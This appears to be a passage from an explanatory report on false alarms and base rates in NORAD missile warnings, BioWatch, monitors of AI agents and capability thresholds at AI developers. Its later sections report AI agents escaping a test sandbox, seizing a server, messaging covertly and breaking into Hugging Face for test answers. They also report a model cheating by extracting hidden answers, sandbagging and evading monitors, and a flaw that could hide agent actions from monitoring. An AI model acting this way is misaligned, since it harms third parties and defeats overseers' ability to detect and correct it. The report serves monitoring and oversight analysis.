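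The false warning returned on June 6, when NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to look for the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, says that a software change made after June 3 was supposed to recognise a repeat of the error but did not do so immediately.

NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and added a display of the messages it was sending, which it previously could not see. It also built a separate $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks off the live system. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Before this, they had to alert the bombers after any indication of an attack.

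#### How close the false alarms came to causing a war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had correctly judged the data to be false, and senior leaders would have had to approve many further steps before an attack. But GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since forces can react too early and still be several steps from launching a weapon.

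Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that another false alert was possible, but that there was no chance of irreversible action because people checked the data. The record is too short to support such confidence. Even if each threat assessment conference had a 45% chance of wrongly leading to a missile attack conference, there would still be a 5% chance that none of five did. The reasons for thinking the real risk was much lower come from the system's design, such as its independent sensors.

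The political scientist Scott Sagan has also questioned the design. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. During a test, the satellites would have had a real launch to detect while NORAD's display was wrong, so the cross-check might have seemed to confirm an attack.

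Starting bomber engines was a small step, but it may have carried some risk, because precautions on one side could have looked like preparations for war to the other. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

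The checks could also have led officers to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers used to recognising stray data could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Missiles from submarines could have destroyed many of the sensors and command posts soon after launch, leaving the officers little time to change their minds.

### BioWatch

Missile-warning officers had minutes to decide and could consult a second kind of sensor. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the United States set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks, takes up to a day and a half to raise an alarm. For years, its two stages were prone to the same error.

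#### The two laboratory stages

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes how BioWatch checks the air for dangerous germs. A sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours, and workers then take the filter to a laboratory. The laboratory first screens it for the germs' DNA, using one test for each germ. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory runs several more tests for other genetic features of that germ. If those are positive too, it declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, which can come 12 to 36 hours after the sampler first collects the germ.

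From 2003 to 2014, there were 149 such results, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. The number per year ranged from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007, except in 2013 and 2014, when there were none.

The false alarm rate per sample was very low. A network of about 600 samplers, the number in 2015, collects about 219,000 filters a year at one filter per sampler per day. If the network was the same size in 2007, its worst year, only about 1 filter in 7,000 gave a false alarm that year. Yet every alarm during the twelve years was false. If BioWatch had also detected one real attack in that time, the PPV would still have been only 0.7%.

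All 149 results came from tests for two types of bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia. Most came from the tularemia tests, which reacted to a harmless relative of *F. tularensis* that lives naturally in the environment. Until late 2011, laboratories used tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for both stages. The harmless relative could trigger a positive result in both, so the second stage often failed to correct the first stage's error.

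This would have been hard to discover in advance. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common these harmless relatives were. The government also installed the first samplers within 80 days of announcing the programme, which left little time for trials in ordinary city air.

Between 2011 and 2012, BioWatch adopted a stricter standard for a positive test, replaced the screening tests with ones that look for different genetic features, and added tests that distinguish dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. The alarms then stopped, at least through 2014. GAO did not examine whether the changes were responsible, and noted that the number of alarms had varied widely in earlier years for unexplained reasons. The stricter standard could also have made the tests less sensitive, which wouldn't be noticeable in a period without attacks.

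#### What officials did with the alarms

After a positive result, local health officials, emergency workers and federal staff decide whether it indicates a threat. HSToday points out that acting on a false alarm could mean closing airports or giving people medicine they don't need. *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that officials disregarded the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

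This final stage prevented needless mass treatment, but nobody knows how well it would recognise an attack. By the rule of three, 149 false alarms are compatible with up to about 2% of alarms being true, so officials can't safely assume the next one will be false.

Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positive" because the samplers had detected something in the air, even if it was harmless. CDC scientists used the term anyway. They disagreed about what counts as a true alarm. Some of the 149 results were nearly right as detections of germs in the air, but all were wrong as warnings of an attack or a threat to health.

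#### What reviewers concluded

GAO's 2015 report found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lacked reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack. DHS said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but it had never set the technical requirements needed to test that claim. DHS could not release live germs in a city, so it relied on laboratory chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models. GAO recommended that DHS not upgrade BioWatch until it had established what the existing system could do, and DHS agreed.

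The benefit of an early warning is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly officials distribute medicine. BioWatch had cost $1.6 billion by 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later called it a failure. Defense Daily reports that the commission found it far too slow and questioned its accuracy.

Despite these criticisms, BioWatch could be worth its cost if it would detect an attack in time, because even a very unlikely attack matters if it could kill tens of thousands of people. The reviewers' strongest objection is that nobody has established the system's sensitivity, so its expected benefit is unknown.

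DHS planned a replacement with more stages, called Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes a combination of sensors, anomaly-detection software, sample collectors and on-site screening devices. The sensors were meant to trigger the later steps. According to HSToday, the trigger technology detected simulated virus in only 8 of 168 attempts in tests that a congressional committee cited in 2019. If it did no better in use, the system would catch at most about 5% of virus attacks, however good the later stages were.

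DHS later put BD21 on hold to assess its capabilities, as Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports. BioWatch is still running. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers local agencies $35 million to continue work that includes collecting filters daily from more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas.

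## Monitors that screen the actions of AI systems

A widely used AI system may have a million sessions in a day, several times the number of air samples BioWatch collects in a year. People can't read every session, so developers run monitors, programs that score what the AI system does and flag whatever looks dangerous. Many monitors are language models. If seriously harmful sessions are as rare as developers hope, nearly all the flags will be false.

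### What monitors score and who handles the flags

A monitor can score a request, a single action or a whole session. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests before a model receives them. In Codex, its coding tool, users can turn on a mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Other monitors read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works, and look for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage.

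OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company also scores whole sessions. A model that works for days can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would not approve. The monitor follows the session as it runs, and can pause it and alert the user. If the user decides the alarm was false, the model continues.

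Flags from the monitors that read a model's reasoning go to security and research staff instead. The most severe flags page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. A needless pause may delay a user by a few minutes, whereas a needless shutdown can waste a long experiment. If both would prevent the same harm, the shutdown therefore has the higher break-even probability.

### StepShield's four monitors

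*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four monitors of AI agents that write and run code. It defines a rogue agent as one that departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by stealing data or deleting a database. The researchers couldn't publish real cases, so they had language models generate runs modelled on 127 incident patterns. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. Each clean run performs the same task as one of the rogue runs, without the violation.

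The table gives the results, with the PPV at two base rates: the 8.1% that Felicia and colleagues used, and an illustrative 1 in 10,000.

| Monitor | How it works | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV at 8.1% | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | A language model reads each step in context | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.17% |
| HybridGuard | Text patterns, plus a language model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.017% |
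| StaticGuard | 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.011% |
| ConstraintGuard | 23 types of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a set folder | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 0.0096% |

About 1 in 590 of LLMJudge's alarms is true at the lower base rate. ConstraintGuard flagged 26 rogue runs and 27 clean ones, so its alarms are uninformative at either base rate.

The 8.1% rate that Felicia and colleagues call realistic is only the share of rogue runs they put in a larger test set, 639 of 7,935. They defend it as conservative because other studies found higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in a benchmark called ToolEmu and 62.5% to 82.2% in one called AgentHarm. Researchers built those benchmarks to expose unsafe behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Felicia and colleagues also say they generated their runs partly because genuine rogue events are "too rare for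 statistical evaluation". That conflicts with a rate of 8.1%, at which a team could collect 100 examples from about 1,200 real runs.

The false positive rate is uncertain too, because it comes from only about 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 11.6%, which would put the PPV between 42% and 76% even if the base rate is 8.1%. The larger test set contains 6,657 other harmless runs that could have given a much more precise figure, but Felicia and colleagues took only the base rate from it. Those harmless runs may be easier to recognise as harmless than clean runs that copy a rogue run's task, but all the generated runs are tidier than real logs, so the false positive rate in practice could be higher or lower.

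LLMJudge runs on GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers replaced that model with o4-mini, sensitivity fell to 88% but the false positive rate fell to 0.9%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this would raise the PPV from 0.17% to about 1%. Felicia and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1-mini for its balance of sensitivity and cost. In a million runs at this base rate, GPT-4.1-mini would catch about 7 more rogue runs than o4-mini and raise about 47,000 more false alarms, or roughly 6,400 for each extra rogue run. Leaving aside what the models cost to run, GPT-4.1-mini is the better choice only if catching a rogue run is worth more than 6,400 needless responses. This comparison is rough because o4-mini's false positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 108 runs.

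StaticGuard is even less useful than its PPV suggests. A rogue run counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any step, and over three-quarters of StaticGuard's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. A reviewer who looked straight away would find harmless code and probably dismiss the alarm. LLMJudge did much better, with 93% of its detections coming at or after the first harmful step.

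HybridGuard has two stages but performs worse than LLMJudge alone. Its pattern matcher decides whenever it is confident, including when it classifies a step as clearly rogue, and sends only uncertain steps to the language model, so the language model can't correct the pattern matcher's confident mistakes.

### How balanced tests and AUROC hide false alarms

In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, a monitor can have a high false positive rate and still score well. *PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 runs in matched pairs, one ethical and one unethical, and monitors must predict the unethical action from the innocent-looking steps before it. The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. On this balanced set, Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, so Gemma3-27B seems slightly better.

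The order reverses when only 8% of runs are unethical. GPT-5.4 then has a PPV of 100%, because it raised no false alarms, and Gemma3-27B has a PPV of 35%. But GPT-5.4 misses 31% of the unethical runs, while Gemma3-27B misses only 14%. None of the models that *PreAct-Bench* evaluated met both of its conditions, which were to miss at most 25% of unethical runs and to have a PPV of at least 70%.

Gemma3-27B's published figures imply a false positive rate of about 14%. On the balanced set, about 86% of its alarms would be true, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 0.06% would be. GPT-5.4's perfect PPV may not hold at that base rate either. If it screened all 500 ethical runs without raising an alarm, its false positive rate could still be up to about 0.6% by the rule of three, and its PPV could then be as low as about 1%.

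Researchers also report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which does not account for the base rate. Most of this area comes from false positive rates too high for a busy monitor to ever use. If a team can handle false alarms from only 1 in 5,000 harmless sessions, only the leftmost 0.02% of the curve matters. One monitor might catch every event within that range and another might catch none, yet their AUROCs could differ by as little as 0.0002.

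*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows how far an AUROC can be from a PPV. The paper studies silent failures, in which an agent gives up on a task but reports no error and answers fluently. The monitor measures how much the activity inside the agent's language model differs from that in successful runs. Its threshold allows false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone.

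In this test, 596 of the 660 runs were failures. At that base rate, about 98% of the monitor's alarms would be true. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that this share, the positive predictive value (PPV), would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 63%, so the PPV would be about 0.06% if 1 in 10,000 runs failed. The AUROC is the same at all four base rates.

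Naagarajan and Streif also asked a language model whether each run had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of them failures. The labels were right about 90% of the time because almost all the runs had failed. But the model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

Some tests overstate how often monitors would raise false alarms in use. Felicia and colleagues note that even the leading single-message classifiers flag 30% to 60% of safe messages that closely resemble harmful ones. If such messages are uncommon in ordinary traffic, the overall false positive rate could be far lower.

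### A budget of 200 reviews a day

Suppose a developer has a million sessions a day, 10 of them seriously harmful, and enough staff to review 200 flags a day. If people check every flag, the monitor's false positive rate can't exceed about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. At LLMJudge's rate of 5.6%, the monitor would raise about 56,000 false flags a day, 280 times what the staff could review.

An automated second check lets the developer set a lower threshold, so the monitor catches more harmful sessions. The table uses the indicator from earlier sections whose scores for true events average three standard deviations above those for harmless cases. The second check passes on 90% of true alarms and some share of the false ones. Each row uses the lowest threshold that sends people no more than 200 flags a day.

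| False alarms that the second check passes on | Highest false positive rate for the monitor | Monitor's flags per day | Harmful sessions that reach a reviewer, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no second check) | 0.02% | 200 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.04% | about 400 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.2% | about 2,000 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 1.9% | about 19,300 | 7.4 |

A second check that clears only half of the false alarms is hardly worth having, because it also loses a tenth of the true ones. One that clears 99% lets the monitor have a false positive rate almost a hundred times higher and more than doubles the number of harmful sessions that people see. If the monitor had LLMJudge's false positive rate, the second check would have to clear all but about 1 in 290 of the false alarms.

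Even in the last row, more than 96% of the flags that reach reviewers are false. If reviewers missed 30% of the true flags, as the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment did with rare tools, they would recognise about 5 harmful sessions a day instead of 7.4.

If only 1 session a day were harmful instead of 10, the permitted false positive rates would barely change, but without a second check the staff would see a harmful session only about once every three or four days.

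Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for people to review, not to replace the reviewers. Another way to stay within the budget is therefore to review the 200 sessions with the highest scores each day. The workload then stays the same even if a software update suddenly raises all the scores. The disadvantage is that it also stays the same on a day with many more harmful sessions than usual.

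Finding a few of the harmful sessions may be enough if the sessions are connected, because investigators can trace the rest from those few. With no second check, each harmful session has a 29% chance of reaching a reviewer. If those chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten reaches a reviewer. But connected sessions are likely to resemble each other, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all.

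### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and looked for answers to the test.

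OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts before and after the intrusion, but OpenAI did not detect it while it was happening. This table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
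| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server that supplied software to the agents | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, shut it down and blocked the methods they had used; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and linked the agents to the intrusion the next day |

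Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July was not part of that attack. OpenAI made the connection when investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

The first two alerts were true alarms. When the security tool flagged the scan on 27 June, the agents had already gained administrator access to the server, and investigating staff found that the agents were using it to exchange messages. But OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not see how significant this was, even after the second alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

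OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let the test continue in June. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an online critique, faults the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One possible explanation is that a network scan, which would be alarming in an accounts department, is much less surprising during a test of hacking ability and so has a lower likelihood ratio there. Stopping that test might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents later used a different flaw to get out.

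Outside investigators have not checked this account of the alerts. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The first two alerts and the last one fell outside that period. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was not part of their task.

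### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, this monitoring concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests like ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran the checking model from Codex on some of the sessions involved, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

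These results measure the monitors' sensitivity to an incident that OpenAI had already studied. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the monitors may do worse on an unfamiliar kind. The results also leave out how many harmless sessions the same monitors would flag. The security team would probably have noticed an alert about the agents if it had been one of three that week, but could easily have missed it among 3,000.

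The evidence for OpenAI's monitor of long sessions also omits the number of unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

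Neither document gives the monitors' false positive rate, the number of alerts a day, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, or the number of people who review them. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate the monitors' PPV or judge whether the reviewers can keep up.

OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Suppose the base rate of harmful sessions fell from 10% in tests to 0.1% among customers. With LLMJudge's error rates, the share of alarms that are true would then fall from 65% to 1.7%.

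The base rate also varied within ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Reviewers who can identify such tasks in advance could catch more harmful sessions with the same number of reviews by using a lower threshold for those tasks and a higher one for the rest.

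In June, the test continued after staff had investigated the alert. Since the incident, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The number of harmless activities they pause therefore depends on how quickly they can recognise false alerts. If staff received 20 false alerts a day and cleared 18 of them in time, they would pause two harmless experiments every day.

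OpenAI also plans to monitor every task in which a model can use tools. This would cover research tests like the one that led to the intrusion, but it would add many harmless sessions. Unless the false positive rate falls as coverage grows, staff will have more false alarms to clear within their 30 minutes.

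## Trigger points for whole AI models

A monitor may score a million sessions in a day, but a developer decides only a few times a year whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one had. Each decision affects everyone who uses the model, and a mistake in either direction has serious consequences. Developers therefore set trigger points in advance, such as a test result at which they will add safeguards or stop training.

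It is hard to tell from so few decisions how often a trigger point fails. Suppose a developer clears ten models, and later evidence shows it was right every time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the chance of wrongly clearing a model could still be as high as 26%. The tests also change from one model to the next, so the ten decisions don't all measure the same error rate.

### Capability and catastrophe

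A reading for a whole model shows what the model can do or tends to do. A catastrophe needs more than that: someone has to misuse the model, or the model has to act dangerously by itself, and the safeguards have to fail. So:

probability of catastrophe = probability that the model has the capability × probability of catastrophe if it does

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out major cyberattacks alone, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 comes back positive. The odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of 71%. If a model with this capability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without extra safeguards, the probability of catastrophe is 0.07%. Of 1,000 such alarms, about 710 would correctly identify the capability, and on average fewer than one would be followed by a catastrophe.

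Dangerous capabilities can quickly become common. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company placed at its highest level for cybersecurity. Less than two months later, OpenAI released a second model at that level, GPT-6.1 Terra, at a tenth of Astra's price per token, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). An evaluator who relied on the base rate from a year earlier, when no model had this capability, would have been far too sceptical of a positive reading.

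Evaluators can also check the claim about capability by giving the model harder tasks, but they can't safely check the claim about catastrophe. A developer can therefore score its trigger points by whether later tests confirm the capability.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

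| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
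| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, while one rated High in self-improvement needs only stronger security. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are enough, so it can end the halt on its own.

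Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and can ask experts for a deeper study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework calls for tests with high precision and high sensitivity but doesn't specify how high either should be.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Another threshold concerns the speed of AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the version in force since July 2026, a model reaches this threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research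 is a plausible cause. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.

### What "cannot rule out" means

As a precaution, OpenAI has often treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without definitive evidence that they had. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other tools, as High capability in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability in cybersecurity.

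On 7 August 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to the Critical level. After testing Astra, then unreleased, for a few days, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security, expanded its monitoring and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

The evidence was much stronger by 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating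 system from an ordinary user's account.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a very low standard. If a model fails at all 20 attempts to break into a system, its true success rate could still be almost 14%. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools or instructions may reveal more ability. A developer could therefore say it can't rule out a capability in almost any model that comes close to a threshold.

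"Cannot rule out" becomes a usable trigger point only when the developer gives it a probability. If it meant a 5% chance, 19 of every 20 responses to models at exactly that level would be false alarms. Those responses can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs.

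The August alarm about Astra turned out to be right about the capability, but a single case can't show how often such alarms are false.

### When the measurement depends on the scoring

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that it completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

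| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a developer had promised to add safeguards at 40 hours, Sol would be well below the trigger point by METR's usual method and above it by either of the other two. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't include the other two estimates because it covers only chance variation, not the choice of scoring, so running the same test again would not settle whether Sol had passed the trigger point.

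Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the only data on several of the longest tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Because the test gave such weak evidence, the conclusion depended mostly on what METR already had reason to believe. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

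Anthropic's twofold threshold raises a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's central estimate was that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2.

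The choice of method adds to the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

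People who looked at this evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The company said in August that it had not, and in a November filing for its stock market listing it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the company had already crossed it. Both views are possible because the threshold includes expected progress.

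Asking a company's own staff may not resolve such a dispute. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured acceleration. Both figures could be right, since research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

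### A trigger point for each response

Since an indicator reading rarely shows for certain whether a model has a capability, a developer needs to know how likely the capability must be before each response is worthwhile. Suppose a model with the capability has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm if the developer does nothing, so the expected loss from such a model is $5 billion. The developer can run further tests, add safeguards, or pause development. The inputs in this table are hypothetical, and each row includes the measures above it.

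| Response | Total cost | Expected loss prevented | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further tests | $10 million | 20% | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Tests and safeguards | $210 million | 80% | $200 million | $3 billion | 6.7% |
| Tests, safeguards and a pause | $660 million | 95% | $450 million | $750 million | 60% |

By the break-even formula, the trigger point is the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. For tests, the loss prevented is what remains after subtracting the cost of acting on their results. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, it should only run further tests. At 30% it should add safeguards, and at 70% it should also pause.

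A developer that compared a pause only with doing nothing would set the trigger point for pausing much too low. The full set of measures, including the pause, costs $660 million and prevents $4.75 billion of expected loss, so it breaks even at a probability of about 14%. But tests and safeguards provide most of that benefit for less than a third of the cost. Between 14% and 60%, pausing is better than doing nothing but worse than adding safeguards alone.

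These results depend on how well the safeguards work. If tests and safeguards together prevented only 50% of the loss instead of 80%, the trigger point for safeguards would rise to about 13%, and the trigger point for a pause would fall from 60% to 20%. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its safeguards may therefore have good reason to pause even if it has learned nothing new about the model's capabilities.

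The chance of catastrophe given the capability matters just as much, and people know far less about it. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the three trigger points would be ten times higher, and a pause would not be worthwhile even for a model that certainly had the capability. If it were 10%, a pause would be worthwhile once the chance of the capability reached 6%, and "cannot rule out" might then be a reasonable standard for stopping.

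### What the developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work for several reasons in 2026, and most of the delays didn't come from a capability reading alone.

| Date in 2026 | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra | It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
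| 1 September | OpenAI placed Astra at Critical | It released Astra two days later with added safeguards |
| September | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| Autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra needed more time to meet safety standards | OpenAI held it back |
| Late November | Anthropic raised its safety standards | It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks |

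The August decisions roughly follow the example. When OpenAI had only weak evidence about Astra, it ran more tests, tightened security and stopped only the riskier work. The designation in September led to a release with safeguards instead of a longer pause. That can fit the example, even for a model that certainly has the capability, but only if the safeguards already prevent so much of the harm that a pause would prevent little more.

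OpenAI's own test results leave some doubt about that. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests from people trying to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. This is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches high-risk accounts. But it does show why a refusal rate can't be treated as the share of harm prevented.

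OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks too. But Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of runs.

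The September pause followed an escape rather than a new capability reading. An escape is evidence that a model tends to break out and that the safeguards don't contain it. Evidence that the safeguards have failed can lower the trigger point for a pause considerably. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research separately reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

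By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of a model's development, from isolated training to public release. Training now takes place without live internet access. The reviews give OpenAI more points at which to stop a model, and stopping it early affects fewer people than withdrawing a product.

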